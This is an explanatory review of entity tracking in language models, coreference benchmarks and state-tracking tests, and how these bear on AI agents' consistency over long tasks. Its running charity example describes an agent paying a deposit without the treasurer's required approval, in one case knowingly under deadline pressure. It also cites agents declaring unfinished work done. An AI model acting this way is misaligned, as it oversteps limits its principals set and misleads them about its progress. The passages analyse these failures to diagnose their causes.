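# Entity tracking failures and the consistency of AI agents over long tasks

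## Entity tracking, long tasks and the proposed link between them

Entity tracking means keeping a correct account of the things a text mentions and how their properties change. Readers do it all the time without noticing. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) gives the example of a story in which somebody takes a key out of a box that held nothing else. Readers know that the box is now empty without being told. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, needs some equivalent to keep its output consistent with what came earlier.

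AI agents need to track entities for longer. The AI company Anthropic, in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools by itself in a loop, and some agents now work for hours on one task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes failures in which agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift quietly from their goal. Losing track of a decision sounds like poor entity tracking, but drifting from a goal may be a different problem.

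Suppose a charity asks an agent to arrange a one-day workshop on 12 June. The goal is to bring in new volunteers, and the agent must never pay anyone without the treasurer's approval. In the first hour the agent finds a hall and tells a caterer that it will confirm the numbers by Friday. Then the director writes that the workshop has moved to 19 June. Dozens of messages about parking, chairs and projectors follow.

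The agent now books a coach for 12 June, which was the right date when the task began but has since changed. It doesn't contact the caterer by Friday as promised, because the software around the model shortened the task history and left out the promise. It pays the hall's deposit before the treasurer has replied. It has also been filling seats with long-standing members, who answer their email promptly, so the workshop will be full but will bring in nobody new. The agent has lost track of a changing fact, a commitment, a standing constraint and a goal. To the director, these all look like the same carelessness, but their causes may have little in common.

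### Coreference, state and binding

Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Emma" and "she", or "Emma" and "the treasurer" if Emma holds that post. An entity's state is its properties, location or contents at a given point in a text or task. A change of state can change what an expression refers to. If Emma hands her post to Daniel on Wednesday, "the treasurer" refers to Daniel from then on. An agent that still writes to Emma for the treasurer's approval has made an old-value error, which means it has used an earlier value of the right variable. Some authors call this a stale binding.

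*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) uses a recipe to distinguish three abilities. The cook puts eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder in a bowl, mixes them to a light batter, and makes sure that the final batter has no lumps. A reader must notice that "a bowl" introduces something new, while "the final batter" does not. The reader must also recognize that "a light batter" and "the final batter" refer to the same thing, which is coreference, and understand that the eggs stop being separate eggs once they are mixed in. A reader who resolves the coreference may still lose track of what happened to the eggs, so Kim and Schuster built a separate test of state changes, in which objects move between boxes.

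Binding is the link a model forms between an entity and an attribute given in its context. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use a context in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. The model may know from its training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to link Bob to Thailand while it processes the text, because only the context gives that link. Nothing in this example changes over time, though. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat binding as a prerequisite of entity tracking. A model might bind Bob to Thailand correctly and still go wrong when Bob moves.

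The idea of tracking entities is much older than language models. In *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?* (1968), the linguist Karttunen used "discourse referent" for an entity that a later pronoun or description can pick up again. A year later, in *Discourse Referents*, Karttunen imagined a device that tracks the individuals in a discourse and what speakers have said about them. Such a device must at least recognise when a sentence introduces someone or something new. For example, "It is black" can follow "I have a car" but makes no sense after "I don't have a car", even though both sentences contain the noun phrase "a car".

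In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and, independently, Irene Heim turned this into a formal theory. Kamp's version, discourse representation theory, holds that a hearer builds up a mental representation as the discourse unfolds. The representation has two parts, a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) uses, "A farmer chased a donkey" yields

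[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

and "He caught it" adds two more referents, v and w, with the condition caught(v, w). The hearer then settles the pronouns by setting v = x and w = y. Each sentence in this little story only adds to the record. The charity's workshop asks for more, since the new date has to displace the old one.

### What a transformer does with its context

Whether a language model keeps anything like the tidy record that Kamp's hearer keeps is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the model processes text. Most current language models are transformers. A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. A transformer first splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One of the Llama models, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer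 then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that refine them. Researchers call the vector at a given token and layer an activation.

Each layer adds its result to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If e is the token's initial vector, and a and m are what the two parts of each layer contribute, then the stream after two layers is, leaving aside some rescaling,

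e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Information that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The m terms come from a part of the layer that works on each token separately. The a terms come from attention, which copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. Without attention, the model would process "it" with no access to "donkey".

In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the director's second message cannot change what the model computed at the words "12 June" in the first. The model must either mark the change somewhere later in the text or work out which date applies when a question about the date arises.

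At the end of the stack, the model converts the last vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run uses only the text so far and the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, can therefore help a model, because the written steps become part of the text that later runs can use.

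Researchers have two main ways of looking inside a model. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes a probe that computes P(yes) = σ(x·w), where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers could train such a probe to tell, from the activations at the end of the charity's messages, whether the workshop is on 19 June. If the probe does well on messages it has not seen, the activations contain that information in a readable form, though the model may not use it.

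Researchers can test what a model uses by replacing an activation and observing the output. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at a chosen layer and token with one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere.

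Feng and Steinhardt apply the same procedure to binding. They run the model on two contexts that contain different people and countries. They then replace the activations at a single name or country in the first context with those from the second, and question the model about every person. They also hold the activations at the other names and countries fixed so that the replacement cannot affect them. Otherwise, a changed answer might reflect how the model builds its representations of later words rather than where it stores the link between a person and a country.

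### The agent loop

An agent combines this machinery with ordinary software. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, describes the accumulated text as consisting of tool outputs, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages.

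When something changes partway through a task, such as the folder the agent is working in, Codex usually leaves the earlier message as it is and appends a new one with the new value. It does this because reprocessing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, and the system can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. This design is directly relevant to old-value errors, because the old value remains in the context and the model has to work out which value is current.

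A model's context window limits the total number of tokens in its input and output, so the prompt cannot grow indefinitely. When the prompt passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with something shorter, which developers call compaction. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the model summarises the history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. The promise to the caterer is one such detail. A state record can replace or supplement the summary. It is an explicit list of the facts that currently hold, which the model or ordinary code keeps up to date.

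The complaint that "the agent forgot" is therefore ambiguous. Chen and colleagues separate the agent, meaning the model and the way developers prompt it, from the harness, the software that runs the loop, the tools and the memory. They also distinguish three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task takes, how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to another. A long task can run in a short context if the harness summarises often, and even a model with a very large context window has no information from earlier sessions if each one starts blank. When compaction removes a promise from the context, the model might have kept that promise if the harness had left it there.

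### Four explanations of one broken rule

A standing constraint is a rule that stays in force over later steps until someone revokes it. Constraint drift is the growing violation of such a rule as a task or conversation continues. A single breach is not drift; an agent that ignores a rule from the first minute has a different problem. Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the objective that its user or developer gave it. Both terms describe behaviour and leave the cause open. The deposit that the agent paid without the treasurer's approval could have come about in at least four ways:

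1. The information is gone. Compaction has dropped the rule, and nothing in the context mentions approval any more.
2. The information is present, but the agent uses the wrong version. Emma approved the payment on Thursday, a day after Daniel took over as treasurer, and both facts are in the history.
3. The agent can recite the rule but does not apply it. Anyone who asks gets the rule word for word; then the invoice arrives, and the agent pays.
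4. Other pressures outweigh the rule. The hall threatens to release the date within the hour, and the agent, with the rule in its written steps, decides that the booking matters more.

Searching the context is enough to show whether the rule is gone. Asking the agent who the treasurer is will reveal a wrong version. The last two cases are harder to tell apart because the agent answers every question correctly in both. The obvious test is to remove the pressure by having the hall stop its threats. If the agent then waits for approval, something was outweighing the rule, but if it still pays, the rule played no part in the decision.

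Of these cases, only the wrong version is plainly an entity tracking failure. Better tracking cannot recover text that the harness has deleted, and an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to meet a deadline has tracked the rule correctly. Cases where the agent can recite a rule but doesn't apply it are harder to classify. A direct question about payments prompts the model to look up the rule, but an invoice does not unless the model makes the connection unaided. This could be called a failure to track the rule or a failure to use what was tracked, and the choice affects how strong the evidence about the link looks. Here entity tracking means keeping the account, not acting on it.

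### Three versions of the link

Researchers who study entity tracking tend to think that other abilities depend on it. Kim and Schuster call it a prerequisite for understanding long contexts and writing coherent text, and Tang and colleagues say models draw on it in chess, extended conversation and complex reasoning. Chen and colleagues define an agent's coherence as the consistency of its actions with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan". Taken literally, this definition nearly makes every inconsistent agent a poor tracker. Whether inconsistent agents are always poor trackers should stay an open question, because the agent that pays under pressure may have a perfect account of the facts and still depart from the plan.

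The proposed link comes in versions of different strength, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

In the shared-mechanism version, a model uses the same internal machinery to bind Bob to Thailand, to bind "payments" to "only with approval", and to keep the goal attached to the task. To support it, researchers would have to find the components that carry entity states in a simple test, alter them during an agent's task, and see its constraints or goals fail in the way they predicted from the alteration. Damaging unrelated components of the same size should have much less effect, since almost any large enough damage to a model makes it a worse agent. Finding the same components active in both settings would not be enough. Tang and colleagues caution that overlap between components is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to do the same job.

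A weaker claim is that models that track entities well are also more consistent agents. A correlation across many models would support this, but larger and better-trained models tend to do better at nearly everything. Tracking scores would therefore have to predict consistency among models of similar general ability. The harness would also have to be held fixed because, as Chen and colleagues note, the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A better test would be to train a model on entity tracking alone and see whether it becomes a more consistent agent. Even a strong correlation would be compatible with entirely separate mechanisms for tracking and consistency.

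The version of the link that matters most to the charity is causal contribution within a task, meaning that in a particular run the agent went wrong because its account of the situation was wrong, and would have acted properly with a correct one. Whether this is true of most failures is a separate question from whether any machinery is shared, since many failures could arise this way without shared machinery, and most could have another cause, such as compaction, even if all of it is shared. Testing for causal contribution means repeating the run from the same point, once with the account corrected, say by a note that the workshop is on 19 June and that Daniel is now treasurer, and once with it deliberately falsified, to see whether the errors change with the account. If the note also repeats the payment rule and the agent then acts properly, nobody can tell whether the corrected facts or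 the reminder made the difference. A fair comparison needs another run in which the note repeats the rule but does not correct the facts.

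## Coreference in long documents

An agent that reads the charity's messages has to work out which concern Emma, which concern Daniel, and what "it" refers to in "please send it today". Computational linguists call this task coreference resolution. A system finds the expressions in a text that refer to something, called mentions, and groups those that refer to the same thing into a chain. In "Emma has seen the invoice. She will ask the hall about it", the correct chains are {Emma, She} and {the invoice, it}, and "the hall" belongs to neither.

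*The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (Bourgois and Poibeau, 2025) describes a system for French novels that keeps the steps separate, which makes errors easier to trace. One neural network marks the mentions, including nested ones such as "her" in "her husband". For each pronoun, the system then takes the previous 30 mentions as candidates, and for each name or common noun, the previous 300. A second network takes each pair of mentions, along with features such as gender, number and distance, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The system links the mention to the highest-scoring candidate, or to nothing if every score is below 0.5. Linked mentions form a chain.

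The two limits differ because pronouns appear close to what they refer to. In the novels, 95% of pronouns come within seven mentions of the previous mention of the same character. For names and common nouns, 95% come within 270 mentions, and the most distant 1% are more than 1,700 mentions away. Even so, distance causes few of the individual errors. When Bourgois and Poibeau supplied the correct mentions, the system chose a correct antecedent for 88% of them. For 2%, the right candidate was out of range, and for the other 10%, it was in range but the system chose wrongly. A wrong choice can lead to more errors, though, because any later mention that the system links to the misplaced one also ends up in the wrong chain.

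### Scoring the chains

The three standard coreference scores each have a recall, a precision and an F1. Recall (R) is the share of the correct answer that the system found, precision (P) is the share of the system's output that is correct, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

MUC counts links, and it takes n − 1 links to hold a chain of n mentions together. If the system breaks the chain into p pieces, recall for that chain is (n − p)/(n − 1). B-cubed recall is the share of a mention's true chain that the system put in the same chain as that mention, averaged over all mentions. CEAF compares whole entities by pairing each true chain K with at most one predicted chain R. It chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, where the similarity of a pair is 2|K ∩ R|/(|K| + |R|). Recall is this total divided by the number of true chains, and precision is the total divided by the number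 of predicted chains.

Suppose a text mentions Daniel ten times and a system splits those mentions into two chains of five. The system recovers eight of the nine links between mentions and adds no wrong ones. Each mention is grouped with five of the ten mentions it belongs with, counting itself. CEAF can match the true chain to only one of the two halves, with a similarity of 10/15.

| Score | Recall | Precision | F1 |
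|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 8/9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| B-cubed | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CEAF | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 |

The average of the three F1 values, 0.68, is the CoNLL F1, which most researchers report as their main result, usually multiplied by 100.

For the charity, such a split might put the first five mentions, which call him "Daniel", in one chain and the last five, which call him "the new treasurer", in another. Neither chain contains anything false, but an agent that relied on them would treat him as two people, one who must approve payments and another who is on holiday until Friday, and would have no reason to expect a delay. The opposite error, merging two chains of five into one chain of ten, gets exactly the same F1 scores because recall and precision swap values. It is arguably worse for the charity, since an agent that has merged Emma and Daniel may accept her approval as his.

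The three scores differ more as chains grow. If a system splits a chain of a thousand mentions into ten pieces of a hundred, MUC is still 0.995, but B-cubed falls to 0.18 and CEAF to 0.03. The average is 0.40, although the system has made only nine breaks.

### Deciding which entities to keep

A system that compares every mention with every earlier one soon runs out of memory, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of mentions. A common alternative reads from left to right and keeps one vector for each entity, comparing each new mention only with the entities found so far. In a long text, the set of vectors can still become unwieldy, so several groups have built systems with a fixed number of slots. Once the slots are full, these systems must drop an entity to make room for a new one.

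*Learning to Ignore* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2020) gave a reason to think that a limited number of memory slots could work. It counts an entity as active from its first mention to its last. In LitBank, a collection of excerpts from the beginnings of 100 English novels, a single excerpt can contain 199 entities, but no more than 18 are ever active at once, so 18 slots would be enough for a system with perfect foresight. The paper's system learned to predict how many more mentions each entity would get, and dropped the one with the fewest predicted mentions. With five slots, it scored 70.3 on LitBank, while a simple rule that drops the entity that has gone longest without a mention scored 57.8. With twenty slots, the scores were 75.1 and 74.4, and a version that never dropped anything scored 76.5.

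The simple rule goes wrong when a text leaves a subject and comes back to it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Cache for Long Document Neural Coreference Resolution*, give the example of an article about Marie Curie that turns to Pierre Curie, then to radium, and then continues with "She won the Nobel Prize". They found that 6% of LitBank's entities account for 97% of the cases in which a system needs an entity it has already dropped. To fix this, they divide the slots between recently mentioned and frequently mentioned entities. On WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles, the share of mentions whose entity was missing fell from 4.8% to 3.0% with 50 slots, and F1 rose by nearly 30 points for the entities spread most widely through the text.

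Luo, Si and colleagues (2025), in *MEIC-DT*, fold frequency and recency into one number. When the slots are full, their system drops the entity with the lowest value of

(m/a) × (1 + 1/(r + δ))

where m is how often the text has mentioned the entity, a is the number of steps since its first mention, r is the number of steps since its latest, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is sensible for novels, whose important characters keep returning. It would be a bad way to keep track of commitments. If the caterer came up once, 200 steps ago, the formula gives about 0.005. A chair-hire firm with five mentions in the last 20 steps, the latest two steps ago, gets 0.375. The caterer goes first, although the agent still owes the caterer an answer by Friday.

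The choice of rule hardly matters once there are enough slots. With 50 slots on LitBank, Luo and colleagues measured 77.0 for their rule, 76.7 for the divided memory and 76.3 for the simple rule, and these gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs. The simple rule's score rose by almost three points when a small transformer compared each new mention with up to 30 earlier mentions of an entity instead of with one blended vector.

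### From excerpts to whole novels

The documents in all these datasets are short compared with a book. OntoNotes, the most widely used, splits its source documents to make annotation easier, and LitBank stops after about 2,000 tokens. Annotation is slow. Bourgois and Poibeau, who annotated three complete French novels published between 1731 and 1923, estimate that a text of 100,000 tokens takes around 40 hours, even when software has already marked the mentions. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing annotation of *Animal Farm* with new ones of *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, which average about 97,000 tokens. It also includes 50 automatically annotated books for training.

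| Dataset | Documents | Average tokens per document | Average tokens between two mentions of the same entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (English) | 3,493 | 467 | 140 |
| LitBank | 100 | 2,105 | 480 |
| French novels | 3 | 95,058 | – |
| BookCoref, annotated by hand | 3 | 76,419 | 34,880 |
| BookCoref, annotated automatically | 50 | 216,626 | 73,432 |

Accuracy falls as texts get longer. Bourgois and Poibeau cut their documents into pieces of equal length and ran the same system on each piece. Its CoNLL F1 was 68.1 on pieces of 3,578 tokens, 59.3 at 37,000 and 60.0 at 76,000. Over that range MUC rose from 88 to 95 while B-cubed fell from 69 to 48, as expected when long chains have a few breaks in them. The levelling-off after 37,000 tokens is weak evidence that accuracy stops falling, because only three of their texts are longer than that and only two are longer than 76,000. A score of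 100 is not a realistic target, since two people who annotated samples of the same novels agreed with each other at a CoNLL F1 of 86.4.

Names help link mentions of the same character across a long document. If the system matches "Sir Ralph Brown" with "Raphael" in several places, Bourgois and Poibeau apply that match to the whole book. A phrase such as "Ralph and Mr. Delmare" is good evidence that these are two people, so the system uses it to avoid merging them elsewhere. These steps raised B-cubed scores by five to ten points on texts of more than 20,000 tokens.

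Martinelli and colleagues tried to find out how much of the decline comes from the systems and how much from the way they are scored. Without extra training, the four systems they tested scored between 41 and 47 on whole books. They then trained three of them on the 50 automatically annotated books and tested each in three ways. In the first, the system read a whole book, and its chains were scored across the whole book. In the second, they scored the same output separately within windows of 1,500 tokens. In the third, the system read only one window at a time.

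| System | Whole book, scored as a whole | Whole book, scored in windows | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longdoc | 67.0 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Dual cache | 52.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Maverick-xl | 61.0 | 73.4 | 82.2 |

The first two columns come from identical output, and Martinelli and colleagues take the gap between them as a sign that the standard scores are biased against long texts. The chain of a thousand mentions suggests they are partly right. However, scoring in windows also fails to penalize a system that treats the Elizabeth of one chapter and the Elizabeth of a later one as two women, which is a serious error for anyone who wants an account of the whole book. The dual cache, Guo and colleagues' divided memory, does well within windows and badly across them, so it is probably consistent only over short stretches. The difference between the second and third columns isolates the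 effect of reading the whole book on decisions within a window, which is a drop of almost nine points for Maverick-xl and only one for Longdoc.

Longdoc descends from a system that Toshniwal and colleagues designed to drop entities from memory, but Martinelli and colleagues ran it with unlimited memory, while the dual cache had 50 slots. Longdoc outperformed the dual cache and, once trained, processed all three books in only 26 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the systems differ in other ways, and because the annotators marked only characters, of whom even a long novel has a few dozen. Still, dropping entities looks less necessary than it did in 2020. Guo and colleagues had themselves conceded that cache design would matter less as hardware improved.

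### Language models and long-range entities

*Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly competition, which this time covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. The organisers added literary texts to test how systems handle entities whose first and last mentions are many words apart. The best specialised system, which combines seven copies of one model, scored 77.1. The best entry based on a large language model scored 74.3. Antoine Bourgois, who had also worked on the French novels, built that entry by training the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the task. The gap between the two kinds of system was 2.8 points, down from 13 a year earlier.

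Training made most of the difference. One participant gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 detailed instructions and up to three worked examples for each dataset, without training it, and it scored 46.2, well below the organisers' baseline of 54.5. The low score is only weak evidence that language models lose track of who is who. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, far behind today's strongest. The datasets also follow different conventions about what counts as a mention, which are hard to learn from three examples, and the entry didn't attempt the pronouns that languages such as Spanish leave out, which are part of the task. *IdentifyMe* (Manikantan, Tapaswi and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the usual output formats and scores don't fully capture what language models understand about reference. Its own test uses multiple-choice questions about who or what a mention in a long narrative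 refers to.

A team from the University of West Bohemia also trained Gemma 3, and its entry finished half a point behind the one by Bourgois overall. But on the documents with the longest-range entities, its score dropped by about 15 points, while the Bourgois entry held steady and had the best results of all. The West Bohemia system scored 66.1 on the Dutch novels and 60.5 on the French ones, compared with 77.4 and 80.2 for the Bourgois system. A larger context window can't explain the difference, because the West Bohemia system could take in up to 55,000 tokens at a time and the Bourgois system only about 3,000.

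Novák and colleagues also measured how far the predicted chains stretched through the text. In both literary datasets, the chains from the winning ensemble and from Bourgois's Gemma entry were much shorter than the correct ones. These systems apparently lose track of characters and treat later mentions as new people, but they can still score around 80 because most links are local. The documents average about 10,000 words, roughly a tenth of a novel.

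It is still unknown how well today's strongest language models would resolve coreference across a whole novel. Martinelli and colleagues tested none of them on BookCoref, partly because they lacked the hardware. The usual method also requires a model to reproduce the entire text with annotations, which would take a context of more than 300,000 tokens for the longest of the three hand-annotated books. *NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) reports a large gap between the best systems tested and human readers on a different long-range dataset.

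### Resolving references first

Coreference chains might help a model answer questions about a long document. Question-answering software often retrieves a few passages and gives the model only those. A passage that says "she refused to sign" is hard to find with a question about Emma, and hard to interpret once found. Replacing "she" with "Emma" beforehand would solve both problems, as long as the chain is correct.

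The gains can be large in a simpler task. Bourgois and Poibeau tried to determine the gender of about 62,000 mentions of fictional characters. Explicit clues such as titles, together with a database of first names, settled 38% of the male mentions and 47% of the female ones. They then gave every mention in a coreference chain the most common gender in that chain. This raised coverage to 92% for men and 93% for women, but lowered precision from 99.8% to 95.4% for men and from 98.8% to 90.4% for women. However, a system can predict gender correctly despite some coreference errors. If it merges two women, the answer is still right, and a split chain does no harm if each piece contains a "Mrs" or a "he". The same errors could lead to a wrong answer about which of the women refused to sign.

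Martinelli and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* of how replacing pronouns with names can go wrong. A character tells Jane Bennet that Miss Bingley knows "her brother" to be in love with Jane, but "wants him to marry Miss Darcy". One version of their software took both "her brother" and "him" to be Mr Darcy, so the edited text would have Miss Bingley wanting Mr Darcy to marry his own sister. A model that reads the original could work out that the brother is Charles Bingley, but the edited text no longer contains the clue.

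Better gender prediction doesn't necessarily improve question answering. Modern language models already resolve pronouns, so replacing the pronouns in a document helps only if it improves on what the model does without it. A fair test would ask the same model the same questions about three versions of a document: the original, one with automatic replacements, and one with replacements that people have checked. The third version would show how much perfect coreference chains could help.

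### What a perfect chain leaves out

The annotations in BookCoref and the French novels cover only characters, whereas the charity's agent has to follow invoices, bookings and deadlines. Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026) point out in *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* that a system can do well on people and fail on events or objects without its CoNLL F1 showing this. They scored links separately for each kind of entity and averaged the results. A system trained on PreCo, a dataset with simple everyday vocabulary, scored 0.82 on PreCo and 0.47 on OntoNotes, even though they supplied the correct mentions in both cases. BookCoref's annotators also skipped expressions with more than one antecedent, such as a "they" that refers to Emma from one sentence and Daniel from another.

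Suppose a system resolved every reference in the charity's messages correctly. It would link "the workshop", "it" and "our volunteer day" in one chain, which would lead to a message with 12 June and another with 19 June. Nothing in the chain would mark 12 June as outdated. The handover from Emma to Daniel is more awkward because the system must take account of it to resolve "the treasurer" correctly, but its output contains only the resulting links, not the handover that explains them.

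Coreference resolution identifies the treasurer in the payment rule, "never pay anyone without the treasurer's approval", but it does not record that the rule is a prohibition, that it still applies a week later, or that it takes priority over the hall's deadline.

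## Tests of tracking changing facts

A model that correctly links every mention of the workshop still has two dates for it and must settle on the right one. Researchers test this ability by describing a starting situation, listing some changes and asking the model for the result. A short program can compute the correct answer, so researchers can make the list as long as they like without paying annotators.

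### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster describe seven boxes, each with up to three everyday objects in it, and then up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, take them out or move them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". In one of their examples, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife:

| Operation | Contents of Box 6 afterwards |
|---|---|
| The glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4 | knife |
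| A gift goes into Box 5 | knife |
| The guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6 | knife, guitar |
| Milk goes into Box 4 | knife, guitar |
| The mirror and the sheet leave Box 3 | knife, guitar |

An answer is correct only if it names the knife and the guitar and nothing else. Box 1 holds a bell throughout, so a model that ignored all five operations and copied the opening description would still get Box 1 right.

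One operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so questions about untouched boxes are common, and they can make a model that tracks nothing look competent. Kim and Schuster found the same problem in a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues. It used seven beakers of coloured liquid, with instructions to pour from one into another or to drain one. A probe that read the beakers' contents from a model's activations was right about three-quarters of the time. But in 87.6% of the cases the beaker either still had its original contents or was empty, and an instruction to drain a beaker is enough to show that it is empty. The probe got 86.8% of these easy cases right and 3.1% of the others.

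Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that changed the box in question. They also left out any operation that simply empties a box, and they placed the objects at random so that a model cannot rely on eggs usually ending up in bowls. A single overall score can hide a large difference between changed and untouched boxes. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) gave the task to Llama 7B, a model from 2023. It scored 28.7% overall, but got 97.9% of the untouched boxes right and 4.3% of the changed ones.

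### Early results and training on code

In Kim and Schuster's first tests, in early 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models could track changes to any real extent. The one they studied most closely still correctly listed the full contents of a box in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to it. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Later that year, GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy also fell as changes accumulated.

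One of their harder versions also tests coreference. Box 0 holds a red guitar and Box 2 a blue one, and the text then mentions moving "the guitar" from Box 2. Identifying this guitar requires tracking what is in Box 2 at that moment, as with "the treasurer" after the handover. GPT-3.5 had some success, but with more operations its accuracy quickly approached that of a baseline that picks at random from the objects mentioned together with the box.

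GPT-3.5 was much better than GPT-3. The two differed in several ways, including training on human feedback, but one GPT-3.5 model had received no such feedback and still beat every GPT-3 model. The GPT-3.5 models had all been trained on a large amount of program code. Kim and Schuster suggested that code might teach tracking because a programmer, or a model imitating one, has to keep track of the current value of each variable.

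Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing openly available models with versions of the same models that had further training on code. The extra training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 model or to Google's Gemma. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, though some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison is not fair. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right. Developers were already routinely including code in their training data by then, so this finding explains a difference between the models of 2022 better than it explains differences between current ones.

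### Room to write steps

Four things tend to increase together in these tests: the length of the input, the number of updates, the number of entities, and the amount of writing a model would need to work through the problem. A falling score therefore does not show which one is responsible. The effect of writing is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without room for written steps.

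Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models with questions that give three people a starting number of points and then list gains, losses and transfers. In one, Leo and Carol start with 15 points each and James with 18. Carol gives Leo 2 points, and Leo then loses 2 and another 3. The correct answer for Leo is 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12. The main test has 60 such questions, with three, five or seven updates. The model must reply with only the final number and is limited to 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room to write out intermediate steps.

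The models got 84.9% of questions with a single update right, but only 31.7% of the main test. Hou and colleagues then repeated the 60 questions with different instructions and limits:

| Instruction | Token limit | Number that counts as the answer | Correct out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final number | 16 | the only number in the reply | 342 (31.7%) |
| Give only the final number | 16 | the last number in the reply | 355 (32.9%) |
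| Give only the final number | 512 | the last number in the reply | 550 (50.9%) |
| Think step by step, answer on the last line | 512 | the last number in the reply | 950 (88.0%) |

When they wrote out their steps, 12 of the 18 models answered all 60 questions correctly, and most of the errors came from three very small models. So nearly all the models could do each update and keep the updates in order if they could write down the intermediate totals.

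In the third row, the longer limit produced 195 more correct answers, but 191 of these came from four models. Two of the four, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the strongest in the study. Under the original rules, Sonnet scored 0 out of 60 and Opus scored 14. Both began to work through the updates despite the instruction to give only a number, and the software cut off all 60 of Sonnet's replies and 45 of Opus's. With a limit of 512 tokens and the same instruction, both scored 60 out of 60.

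Sonnet 4.5 initially scored 0 because it failed to follow a formatting instruction. Read as a measure of capacity, that score would rank it below a model with 350 million parameters, which scored 5. The wording of the request also made a large difference. On a separate set of 30 questions with the same 16-token limit, Sonnet scored 0 with the original wording and 27 with a more casual one. Hou and colleagues conclude that scores should always be reported with the test conditions. The same caution applies to the perfect scores, which were achieved with notes and don't establish how well these models would do without them.

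### Updates and entities

Even models that keep to the format become less accurate as the number of updates grows. When Hou and colleagues lengthened the lists, accuracy without written steps fell from 44.4% at three updates to 0.8% at a hundred. At fifty or more updates, no model got more than two questions out of twenty right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which led the main test with 56 out of 60, answered 21 out of 140 correctly on lists of ten to a hundred updates. Truncation accounted for few of the errors at a hundred updates, where 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number and 326 of those numbers were wrong.

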